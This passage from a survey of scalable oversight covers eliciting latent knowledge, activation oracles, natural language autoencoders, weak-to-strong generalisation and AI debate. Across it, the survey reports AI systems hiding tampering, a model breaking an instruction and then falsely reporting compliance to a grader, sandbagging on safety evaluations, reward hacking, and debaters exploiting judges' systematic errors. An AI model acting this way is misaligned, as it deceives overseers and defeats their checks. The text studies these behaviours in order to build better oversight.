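An overseer could instead leave the knowledge in the model and train the model to answer questions about it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this is difficult. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system has a predictor that forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and it searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

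Some of these actions might let a thief take the diamond and feed the camera a false picture. The predictor can predict that picture only if it somehow represents the tampering, so in this sense it knows about the theft. The owners therefore add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple cases where people are sure what happened.

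Two different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator puts what the predictor represents into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator looks for the point where the diamond is. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
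|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | A diamond | It is there | It is there |
| A thief openly takes it | An empty pedestal | It is gone | It is gone |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | A diamond | It is gone | It is there |

People can supply reliable answers for the first two cases but would be fooled in the third. The simulator is a version of the instrumental policy that Christiano described in 2020, and training may again favour it over honest translation. If people get 100 of 10,000 training answers wrong, a perfect translator matches 99% of the answers and a perfect simulator matches all of them.

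### Why a better-informed overseer does not close the gap

An obvious response is to collect answers about harder cases. Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to do this, and for each one they look for a bad reporter that would still pass.

Suppose a trusted person operates the vault and tries to fool the people watching. People might be able to think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera. The operator uses one of them, while an observer checks three others and finds nothing. Because the operator knows the right answer, a reporter that simulates this observer now loses points. But a reporter that simulates an observer careful enough to check all hundred would pass, and it would still miss an attack that relied on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

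Debate and amplification could teach people about transistors. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that both methods work as well as possible, setting aside obfuscated arguments and every other known problem. People and their AI assistants could then label cases that no unaided person would understand. But the bad reporter could simulate this better-informed team instead and pass again.

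The gap closes only if the team understands everything the predictor knows that bears on the answers, and that may cost too much. Training adjusts a network in whatever way improves its predictions, while the team can learn only through explanations that people can follow. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second model might be far more expensive to train. They want a method that adds little to the cost of the original system, because otherwise developers would have a strong incentive to skip it.

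Imitative generalisation might find the predictor's knowledge with less work than human science would. But the best model of the vault might have no variable for "diamond" or "thief", just as the rows of Christiano's matrix program had no labels. People could use it to predict the video and still not know how to answer the question about the pedestal. Christiano and colleagues concluded that more data alone would not be enough, and that training would also need some pressure that favours the translator. They examined several candidates and found a way each could fail.

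This argument concerns the worst case and does not show that training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues thought it was unclear which reporter would result. A translator might be simpler to learn, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening. To rely on getting a translator, developers would need evidence that the reporter answers truthfully where people are fooled. High scores on questions people can answer do not provide that evidence, because a translator and a human simulator would both get them.

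### Asking a second model about the first one's activations

The reporter gets its information from the predictor's internal state, and researchers now have tools that turn such states into words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples with known answers. These included questions about a conversation's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and questions about which words came just before or after the activations.

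They then tried the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads a model's internals. On models that followed a coded instruction without revealing it, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool. The oracle had not been trained on activations from any model with a secret, so it had generalised well beyond its training. But it often guessed wrong, and because nobody had trained it to express doubt, it usually gave an answer anyway.

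In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tried the published oracles on more realistic tasks and were disappointed. About half the answers in one test were too vague to be wrong. On a problem about arranging plates, the oracle reported that the model was considering the letters in the word "BANANA".

Their most telling test used pairs of puzzles, one complete and one missing a key fact. The researchers inserted the same neutral words into the model's reasoning about both, so the words at that point were identical but the model's internal state differed. They then asked the oracle whether the model was missing information. The oracle gave the same answer for both puzzles in 53 of 54 cases, which suggests that it was mostly recovering nearby words from the activations. *Building better activation oracles* introduced a better training method and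 a broader set of tests, but described its capability gains as marginal.

An oracle's failure to report a concept is also hard to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activations from whether the oracle can put it into words, and studies oracles fine-tuned to have blind spots for particular concepts. If an overseer asks about lead and the oracle reports nothing, the concept may still be present in the model's activations.

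### Descriptions that nobody has to label

To train an oracle, researchers need questions about activations whose answers they already know. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders can be trained without such questions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both are rewarded when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The versions they tested recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

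Anthropic has used these descriptions to audit models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English messages. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, which led the auditors to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. In another case, the model Claude Mythos Preview used macros in a program after being told not to, then added a line saying that it had used none. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model had not mentioned in its output.

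Some of the evidence is causal. In one test, a hidden note told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earned a reward, and the model gave even numbers to users who asked for odd ones. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description of the model's activations, converted the change back into activations and added it to the model's own. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, so the description had captured something that affected its choice.

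Individual claims are much less reliable. The descriptions often mention details that are not in the text, such as a particular king when the text is only about his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several points. They could measure this only for claims about the text, because nobody can observe what a model believes.

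The training objective is part of the problem. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the objective compares each rebuilt activation with a single target, so nothing requires a description to rule out other accounts of the same activation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a test that started an autoencoder on entirely implausible statements. After training, it rebuilt activations nearly as well as a normal one, but 99.3% of its statements were still implausible. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that standard training makes descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. Its alternative, which models the whole range of activations that would fit a description, kept the usefulness and slowed the growth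 in unsupported details.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) ran the closest test to the radiologist's case in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They looked for facts that help a model predict text but that it cannot report well, such as the native language of someone writing an essay in English. They asked the small model Qwen3-8B for such facts in 32 wordings. With almost every wording, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay. The descriptions brought out some of what the model had picked up about the writer's background but could not report well from the essay.

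Results on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved during the first 100 rounds of training, but some got worse over the next 400, even as the rebuilt activations kept getting closer to the originals. Information that matters to an auditor may do little to help rebuild an activation, so training can remove it from the description, and developers who watched only the reconstruction score would miss the loss.

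### Training on questions about the model itself

Researchers can check many claims about a model by running it, and they can use the results as another source of training data. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds an "observer" role to a model, separate from the assistant that talks to users. The observer shares the assistant's weights and answers questions about what the assistant did or will do. Training rewards it for answers that match the assistant's behaviour.

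The researchers tested the observer on kinds of misbehaviour it had not trained on, including flattery, lying under pressure and claiming to have run code. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, the observer averaged 0.907, compared with 0.828 for a more capable model that read the transcripts, 0.796 for activation oracles and 0.776 for asking the assistant. Two larger models trained on the same data scored below 0.7, so sharing the assistant's weights seems to help. Training the observer also made asking the assistant more effective, raising that score to 0.892.

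The paper leaves open whether the observer reports internal states or has only learned to predict the assistant's behaviour. This resembles the choice between the translator and the simulator, because training rewards only answers that agree with what the assistant visibly does. The researchers also advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, since the assistant could learn to evade the observer. This seriously limits the method's use for oversight, because an overseer has to supply the training signal. With a tool that is safe only for audits, developers can detect that something has gone wrong, but they need another way to correct it.

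Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for examining AI systems, plans to train on such questions at a much larger scale. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes an assistant that would turn a question about a model into a computer program that tests it. For example, a program could test when a model deliberately underperforms by generating 20 tasks of some kind and giving each to the model with and without a label marking it as a safety evaluation. Another model would grade the replies from 0 to 10, and the program would report whether the average grade dropped by more than 1.5 points with the label. The assistant would learn to work backwards from such a drop to the kinds of task that cause it.

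The right answer is whatever the program outputs, so nobody has to label the data. *Foundation Models for Oversight* sets a target of about 100,000 programs, based on experiments in published papers, with 10,000 inputs for each, or about a billion training examples in total. The first stage would use about 10,000 examples on a few separate tasks, and Transluce would scale up if the results improved as expected. People could check the assistant's findings by running the code themselves.

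The plan depends on the hypothesis that any well-defined question about oversight can take this form. That is plausible for questions about behaviour but less clear for the diamond, because the program would need to measure whether the diamond is still there, and the camera is not good enough for that. A program could ask another model to judge, but that model might be fooled too. The plan needs evidence that answers learned from measurable facts about a model stay correct for facts that no program can measure. Otherwise, the assistant might give a well-tested answer to a slightly different question, such as whether the vault looks secure.

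### Relying on the model to generalise

A hospital hires a radiologist because she does well on the cases it can check, and it trusts her on the others without ever learning to read scans as she does. Some researchers hope to treat models the same way. The overseer would give imperfect answers to the questions it can handle, and the model would use its own knowledge to generalise correctly from those answers.

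Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, with small models in place of human overseers. They trained a weak model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They measured success by how much of the gap between the two models the strong one recovered:

recovered share = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model).

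If a weak model got 60% right, a strong model trained on its labels got 75%, and the strong model would have got 90% with correct answers, then the strong model recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%. GPT-4 recovered roughly half of the gap on language tasks when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. Changing the training so that GPT-4 favored its own confident answers raised the share to nearly 80%. The results were much worse when the models had to predict which chatbot replies people would prefer.

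The strong model probably succeeded because it already had the relevant concepts, so the weak labels only had to indicate which one to use. A model that has learned from text what a false statement is may need only a few thousand roughly correct examples to start flagging false statements. But a strong model could also learn to copy its supervisor's mistakes, as the human simulator does. Burns and colleagues warned that human errors may be easier for future models to imitate than GPT-2's errors were for GPT-4. Models also learn from text in which people have already done many of these tasks well, and such text may not exist for superhuman tasks.

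Radhakrishnan, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) argued in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that the two approaches complement each other. Scalable oversight improves the supervisor's labels, and weak-to-strong methods get more out of the labels available. The utility could use debate to judge the plans that people can assess with its help, train a model on those judgements, and rely on generalisation for plans that depend on knowledge that comes without an argument. Lang, Huang and Li (2025) tried a version of this in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They gave a weak model arguments from stronger debaters while it learned to label examples, and the strong model trained on its labels did better.

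Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) report a less encouraging experiment in *Super(ficial)-alignment*. They trained strong models on weak supervision with two aims that could conflict, such as being helpful and being harmless. The strong models made some mistakes on matters they knew about and their supervisors did not, and the problem got worse as the difference in ability grew. An overseer would find these mistakes hard to notice because they were concentrated in areas it didn't know about.

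For this approach to be safe, a model would have to generalise to the truth on questions that nobody can check. Researchers can test this only indirectly, by withholding answers they have from the supervisor. The results carry over to people supervising superhuman models only if those models treat human mistakes the way the tested models treat their supervisor's mistakes. In some fields the answers become available later. A patient whose scan was unclear in January may have a definite diagnosis by December, and a chemist could measure the lead in a district's tap water a year after the utility changed disinfectants. But by then people would have drunk the water, and a model that had learned to tamper with the measurements, like the one guarding the diamond, would still appear to have been right.

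## Whether a judge who knows less than the debaters can be relied on

The proofs about debate all rely on a person or a laboratory to correctly answer a small question that the debaters cannot settle between themselves, such as whether one logic gate has the right value or whether a disinfectant dissolves the scale in lead pipes. Given a correct answer, the honest debater can win. Some proofs, such as the one for doubly-efficient debate, also allow answers that vary from person to person, but only if the variation is random. No theorem can show that people will answer correctly, so the safety case based on debate lists good human input as a separate condition.

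*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), by Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, states this assumption more precisely. Irving describes the full argument as a computation M, usually a tree of subquestions, that consults people at the ends of its branches. He models the people as a function H that takes a question and returns a probability for each answer, because different people may answer differently. Debate skips most of M, which is safe only if M(H), the full computation with real people answering, would have given a safe result.

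Elsewhere Irving divides the safety of debate into two conditions. Every slightly altered version of the full computation has to be safe, and training has to produce one of those versions. A bias that people share can make the first condition fail, regardless of training. If everyone who judges the chemistry has wrongly learned that the new disinfectant does not affect scale, a tree of a million people will approve the plan, and a perfect debate will reach the same wrong answer in 21 minutes.

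### Why predictable mistakes are worse than random ones

Suppose people misjudge 2% of final questions. If these errors are random, each question carries the same 2% risk, so a dishonest debater gains nothing by steering towards a particular one. Taking the majority answer of three people then cuts the risk to about 0.12%.

Now suppose people always get the same 2% of questions wrong, so a second and third opinion no longer help. A dishonest debater might have 50 ways to argue for a false claim, each ending at a different question. If the misjudged questions are scattered at random, there is a 64% chance that at least one argument ends at one of them. With 100 arguments, it is 87%. A judge who is right about 98% of questions could get most of this debater's false claims wrong.

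The debater doesn't have to plan any of this, because training reinforces whichever arguments win. Bowkis and colleagues expect that when AI agents do AI safety research, optimisation will likewise concentrate the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The mistakes may not look like human ones, and agents that share weights and training data are more likely to make the same mistake.

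Neural networks can tolerate a surprising amount of random error in their training labels. A network can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one. An image of a 1 then gets about three labels of 1 and about two of each other digit, so the correct label is still the most common. But if two of the twenty extra labels were always 7, an image of a 1 would get about 3.8 labels of 7 and 2.8 of 1, and the network would learn to read it as a 7.

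Even a careful judge can make predictable mistakes. Someone who answers every physics question with Newton's laws will be right about bridges but wrong about the clocks on navigation satellites, which gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground because of relativity. A debater who wanted approval for a faulty navigation system would only have to steer the argument to the clocks. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, is about a more ordinary source of systematic error, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Irving gives an example from his own field, where many organisations plan to use scalable oversight for automated safety research and people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

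### Letting a debater overrule the judge

Irving's proposal rests on a weaker assumption, that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ and that nobody knows in advance which ones. He hopes developers can use other means to deal with questions that people are known to get wrong.

The protocol then gives Bob, who is trying to refute Alice's claim, a new power called Bob rejection. Bob chooses a rule R that marks certain questions. Whenever the debate consults people about a marked question, Bob may replace their answer with any answer he likes. The only limit is

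Pr[R(x) = 1] ≤ ε for a question x drawn from μ,

so he can mark no more questions than people are assumed to get wrong.

Suppose μ gives equal weight to 1,000 questions and ε is 2%, so Bob can mark 20. If people are wrong on at most 20, an honest Bob can mark and correct them all, which leaves Alice no human error to exploit. A dishonest Bob can use the same power to overturn correct answers. If Alice's true claim depends on a single question, Bob marks it and she loses. If the claim depends on whether most of 101 questions have the answer yes, and people say yes to all of them, he can overturn only 20 and she keeps a majority of 81. Irving concludes that, with unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that would survive errors on a fraction ε of the questions. True claims with only fragile arguments therefore lose, as they do in prover-estimator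 debate.

Bob has to discover which answers were wrong, although the judge doesn't. Realistically, there are too many possible questions for him to list the ones he wants to mark. Irving's solution, borrowed from cross-examination, is for developers to save a snapshot of Bob, named Cliff, before the debate. Each time a question comes up, they ask a fresh copy of Cliff whether to reject the human answer. Cliff remembers nothing from one question to the next, so he can't adapt his choices to the course of the debate. Developers can also test him on random questions from μ. For example, if he rejects 60 out of 1,000 human answers, he exceeds a 2% limit and has too much power.

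Cliff has to work out where people go wrong before he knows which questions will matter, and this could be very hard. Irving thought it might be possible to build Cliff up gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but he did not see how, because different branches can consult people about the same questions. Irving was also unsure how much of the result would hold for debaters with limited computing power.

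### Which questions count

The choice of μ causes more trouble. It could be the natural distribution of questions people normally receive, or the distribution of final questions that trained debaters actually reach. Suppose people normally face a million questions and misjudge 20,000 of them. If trained debaters only reach questions among those 20,000, people will be wrong in every debate despite being 98% accurate on the natural distribution.

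Developers can avoid this by measuring errors on the questions that debates reach, which they can identify by observing the trained debaters. But assuming that people are right 98% of the time is then much bolder, because debaters have learned to reach these questions. Developers could also have the protocol report uncertainty whenever its final questions are too unlike those that people handle well. That would be safer, but the protocol would be of little use if it reported uncertainty on most questions for which people need AI advice.

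Wei Dai, commenting on Irving's post, asked how anyone could check ε by experiment when nobody has the right answers to compare with. Dai also gave an example in which the protocol seems to fail even with a perfect judge. Suppose the judge can always say whether a computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. The programs relevant to it are a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob can overrule the judge's answers about all of them and stay within his limit. Alice then loses unless she can prove her claim without the judge.

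The water utility would have the same problem. Questions about lead pipes in one city make up far less than 2% of the questions people normally answer, so Bob could overturn all the evidence about them. A narrower μ would limit how much he could overturn, but developers would then need to know how often people err on that topic.

Asked about choosing ε, Irving made two suggestions. The first is to put more effort into some of the answers. For example, a team of specialists could take a week over each of 500 final questions, and developers could count how often the specialists disagree with the ordinary judge. This helps only with errors that the specialists don't share, and it requires developers to know μ, which Irving acknowledged is hard.

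His other suggestion is to raise ε until the protocol stops making progress on useful tasks, then lower it a little. Irving conceded that this "isn't amazing". It finds how much human error the protocol can allow for while remaining useful, but doesn't measure how often people are wrong. If the protocol can allow for 1% error and people are wrong on 3% of questions, the guarantee fails, and the tuning doesn't reveal this.

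A single error rate may also be too crude to describe a judge. Another reader, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated. Tiredness mostly produces random errors, while manipulation can produce errors in the direction the manipulator chooses. A judge who did well in a test without these pressures might do worse against a debater who has learned to flatter.

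UK AISI also asks in its research agenda whether developers could improve training by giving more weight to the judgements people are confident about. This should help when people know the limits of their knowledge. For example, one chemist who is sure that a disinfectant dissolves scale should count for more than two colleagues who are guessing. But the extra weight would worsen the effect of a shared misconception, since people who have learned the same wrong fact will probably all be confident about it.

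### How much has to reach the judge

A judge can know less than the debaters because the opponent supplies what the judge lacks. In Irving's view, this works only if debater A's opponent, B, knows what A knows. If A is much stronger than B or very different from it, A may find arguments that it can navigate but B cannot defend against. Debate therefore still requires something like full knowledge, but from the opponent instead of the judge.

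The judge still has to learn something. Cryptographers have studied how little a person needs to learn to be sure that a claim is true. Suppose Alice wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. The friend holds them behind his back, swaps them or not, and shows them again. Alice says whether he swapped them. They repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, Alice would have to guess, and she would have about one chance in a million of being right every time. Her friend ends up almost certain that the colours differ, but does not learn what they are. A proof that shows a claim is true and reveals nothing else is called a zero-knowledge proof.

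Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, ask whether oversight could work the same way. Suppose an AI system designs a drug whose molecular structure is a trade secret, and a company that might help develop it wants evidence that the molecule has the claimed properties. Or an employer may need to know whether someone is fit to work at heights without seeing that person's medical records. Both checks need something outside the computer, such as a laboratory test or a physician's judgement. Chiesa and colleagues model the test or judgement as an oracle, a function f that anyone can query but whose workings nobody can inspect.

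The prover, Alice, knows a secret w, called the witness, such as the structure of the molecule. She makes a public claim x, and a public procedure D checks it with the oracle's help. She wants to convince a verifier that there is a w for which

Dᶠ(x, w) = 1,

without revealing w.

Chiesa and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general. Their counterexample can be pictured as a table with a row for each of 2ᵐ molecules and a column for each of m tests. A fair coin toss decides whether each cell contains a 0 for a pass or a 1 for a fail. Alice claims that at least one molecule passes every test, and her witness is such a molecule. For large m, there is about a 37% chance that no molecule passes every test. If m is 100, a verifier who doesn't know the witness and checks a million cells has less than one chance in 10²⁴ of finding a molecule that passes all 100 tests.

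The proof shows that no protocol can convince the verifier of true claims, expose false ones and also keep the molecule hidden.

1. A cheating prover picks a molecule w at random and pretends that it passed every test. She runs the honest prover's program on w and gives it these false results.
2. If no molecule in the real table passes every test, the claim is false and the verifier should reject it.
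3. If w really had passed every test, the honest prover would have sent exactly the same messages, and the verifier should have accepted.
4. The two situations differ only in the row for w. To tell them apart, the verifier must ask for a test of w, and to do that the verifier must know what w is.

The result also rules out witness hiding, a weaker kind of privacy in which the verifier may learn a good deal about the secret but must not be able to recover all of it or find another secret that would pass the check. The proof holds even if the prover and verifier can run for much longer than D, and even if the protocol only has to resist cheating provers with limited computing power. But it shows only that some claims have no such protocol when the oracle's answers are random. Many claims do have one. For example, cryptographers can prove in zero knowledge that a neural network produced a certain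 output, because this requires no outside judgement.

Adding a second debater does not help hide the molecule from the judge. If both debaters know the molecule, the dishonest one can tell the judge. If only Alice knows it, the protocol has to hide it from Bob and the judge together, since they may cooperate. Chiesa and colleagues treat an honest Bob and the judge as one combined verifier that talks to Alice, so a debate that hid the molecule would be a single-prover protocol that hid it, which they have already shown to be impossible. The argument holds only if the honest Bob runs in a reasonable time, because the combined verifier has to do his work too. A Bob with unlimited time could search the whole table and find a passing molecule himself.

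In an ordinary debate about the table, Alice names a molecule, Bob names a test that he says it fails, and the laboratory runs that test. With 100 tests, the judge reads only 108 bits: 100 for the molecule, seven for the number of the test and one for the result. The judge learns the whole secret while reading almost none of the table, so low debate query complexity does not guarantee privacy.

Chiesa and colleagues also found a way to keep the molecule hidden. The laboratory digitally signs each result, and anyone can check the signature but only the laboratory can produce it. Alice has the molecule tested and keeps the signed results to herself. She then proves in zero knowledge that she holds a molecule and a valid signature for each test it passed. Since checking signatures is ordinary computation, the proof needs only a standard cryptographic assumption. The protocol doesn't require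 the verifier to query the laboratory, an honest opponent, or an argument that can survive errors.

In this version, the overseer learns only that the claim is true, which makes it a strong example for the view that an overseer can rule correctly while knowing very little. But the laboratory still has to see the molecule, and everyone has to trust it to sign only genuine results. If the oracle is a person, the signature proves only that the person gave a certain answer, so a systematic error would still have a valid signature.

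The impossibility result also gives little support to the view that an overseer must know everything the model knows, because it shows only that a judge may have to learn the one secret on which a claim depends. In the low-effort debate, the judge learns which molecule passes the tests, but not how Alice found it or why it works. The random table is also an extreme case, because a result for one molecule reveals nothing about any other, whereas chemists can often learn something about a molecule from tests on similar ones.

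These results concern what the judge needs to know to rule correctly. Holland, Zhu and Xue found in September 2026 that a correct verdict does not determine what else a debate conveys to the judge.

### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, at the ILIAD III conference. Irving had by then become chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation working on aligning superintelligence. The record of the event by gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, describes a 90-minute discussion that covered scalable oversight in depth. The two began by stating beliefs they expected the other to reject, and held up a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky went first, saying that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align superintelligence. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

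Yudkowsky's best-known argument against relying on human feedback is that human raters make predictable mistakes that are simple to describe, so a model can easily learn them. For example, if raters tend to trust confident answers, a model might learn this from a few hundred ratings and then sound confident when it is wrong. It will exploit the mistake more as it gets better at getting high ratings.

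Irving accepts much of this, and has called systematic human bias a big issue. He answers that people don't need to be right about everything. An argument can include more evidence than it needs, so that a limited number of mistakes won't change the result. He also hopes that better protocols can work despite some kinds of systematic error.

Both men therefore expect people to make predictable mistakes. They disagree about whether researchers can limit the damage before AI systems become far more capable than people. Bob rejection gives Irving a partial answer when mistakes are rare on a known set of questions. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest when a model has searched for the questions people get wrong, because then nobody knows how common mistakes are on the questions it chooses.

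Leading AI companies plan to train models to have good character, monitor them for signs of deception, and use capable AI systems to supervise others. In an interview recorded in June 2026 with Tom Reed of the podcast *80,000 Hours*, Irving said he thought this combination could work, but he knew of no strong argument that it will. He expected a crucial change as models move beyond human intelligence.

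Christiano held a similar view in November 2026. He heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, but was speaking as a private citizen. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises his view that better graders and fixes for reward hacking should help for the next few generations of models. Graders are the people or models that score a model's work during training, and reward hacking is when a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. But Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Several approaches together might do better, unless they all depend on people judging the same kind of question correctly.

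According to Patel, Christiano hopes that AI systems will solve the problem themselves while they are rapidly improving. He also puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. People might then have very little time to decide whether a solution proposed by AI systems is sound, and Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers of this kind of research to miss the mistakes that matter.

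## What debate experiments have found

The physics debates of 2019 and 2020 revealed ways for a dishonest debater to win. Later experiments have measured how often a judge who knows less than the debaters picks the right answer. Researchers need to know the right answer to score the judge, so they choose questions that experts can answer but the judge can't without help. They then measure how close debate brings the judge to the experts' accuracy. Michael describes this design, known as sandwiching, as the dominant one.

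Sandwiching cannot test the case that most worries supporters of the full-knowledge requirement, in which only the model knows the answer. If nobody but the model has worked out that the disinfectant will put lead in the water, nobody can mark the judge's verdict on the plan. But the experiments can show how much of the debaters' knowledge reaches the judge when other people have that knowledge too. A simple measure is

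share of the gap closed = (assisted accuracy − unaided accuracy) / (expert accuracy − unaided accuracy).

This measure has the same form as the recovered share in the weak-to-strong experiments, and it is negative if debate makes judges worse. It covers only the question the researchers asked, so a judge could close the whole gap and still know almost nothing else that the debaters know.

### Stories that the judge cannot read

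*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the first successful debate experiments. Judges answered hard questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and they had not. Most of the participants belonged to New York University's debate team. One debater defended the right answer and another a wrong one, and both could show the judge short quotations that the software marked as genuine. For comparison, some judges questioned a single expert, who had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. This setup, called consultancy, is meant as a worst case of training on human ratings, because nobody contradicts the expert.

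Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. They started at about 50% because they did not know the story, and the researchers estimated that the best possible score was about 92.5%. Debate therefore closed (84 − 50) / (92.5 − 50), or 80%, of the gap between those two scores, and consultancy closed 56%. Judges saw only 3.5% of the story in an average debate.

In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Judges had to think of the right question to ask, whereas in a debate the opponent could quote the passage. Judges most often got debates wrong because the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence. Greater skill would help honest debaters find that evidence, but it would also make dishonest debaters harder to refute.

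Debate had no such advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, mainly because GPT-4 defended wrong answers so unconvincingly that having an opponent rebut them added little. In consultancies, judges chose the right answer 74% of the time when GPT-4 defended it and 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong one.

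Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, drew stronger arguments from the models. Their debaters wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model that had not read the story picked the most persuasive one. Both people and models judged the debates.

| Experiment | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate | With the story | Share closed by consultancy | Share closed by debate |
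|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts, human judges | 50% | 74% | 84% | 92.5% | 56% | 80% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 experts, human judges | 50% | 80% | 78% | 92.5% | 71% | 66% |
| Khan and colleagues, model experts, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more | 45–62% | 70–97% |
| Khan and colleagues, model experts, model judges | 48% | 54% | 75.6% | 92.5% | 13% | 62% |

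The third row gives ranges because Khan and colleagues did not test people who had read the stories. Readers in an earlier study scored 89% on a set that included more doubtful questions, so the true figure is between 89% and 100%.

Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more. Judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Michael saw a weakness in the comparison, which is that the model acting as judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. At that rate, an accuracy of 54% means that it believed truthful consultants about 94% of the time and lying ones about 86%, so almost any method would look good by comparison.

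The debaters in these experiments could settle many disputes by quoting the story. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage, which suggests that part of the gain comes from finding evidence rather than checking arguments better. A debater at the water utility could quote a pipe record in the same way, but the radiologist who goes by the look of a shadow has no passage to quote.

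### When the judge sees the same evidence

An overseer often has all the records but lacks the skill to make sense of them. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), researchers at Google DeepMind had weaker language models judge stronger ones on tasks including mathematics, programming and logic. They compared debate with consultancy and with a judge answering alone. On tasks where no text was hidden from the judge, debate did only slightly better than the lone judge or no better, so it did little or nothing to make up for the judge's lack of skill. According to Michael, the team got no positive results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, or on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

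One might expect this result if the judge lacks skill rather than information. A reader who is missing a page of a story needs only that page, but someone who can't follow the chemistry of lead pipes may get little from hearing two chemists argue about it. The researchers remained optimistic about debate, partly because it was less likely than consultancy to reinforce wrong answers when the stronger model could choose which answer to defend.

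Elasky and colleagues found larger gains with newer models. In their experiments, one model, the proposer, solves a problem, and a critic then says whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge, who sees the problem and the whole exchange, labels the solution right or wrong. The critic may agree, so neither model has to defend an answer it believes is false. The problems came from programming contests and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

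| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the instructions |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4, not significant |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2, not significant |

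Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. There, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's, so debate closed nearly all of the gap between them. Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. The share they approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, which matters for training because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for a mistake.

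The critic's first message accounted for the whole gain, although in theory debate reaches hard questions by narrowing a dispute over many rounds. Judges who also read the later rounds reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time.

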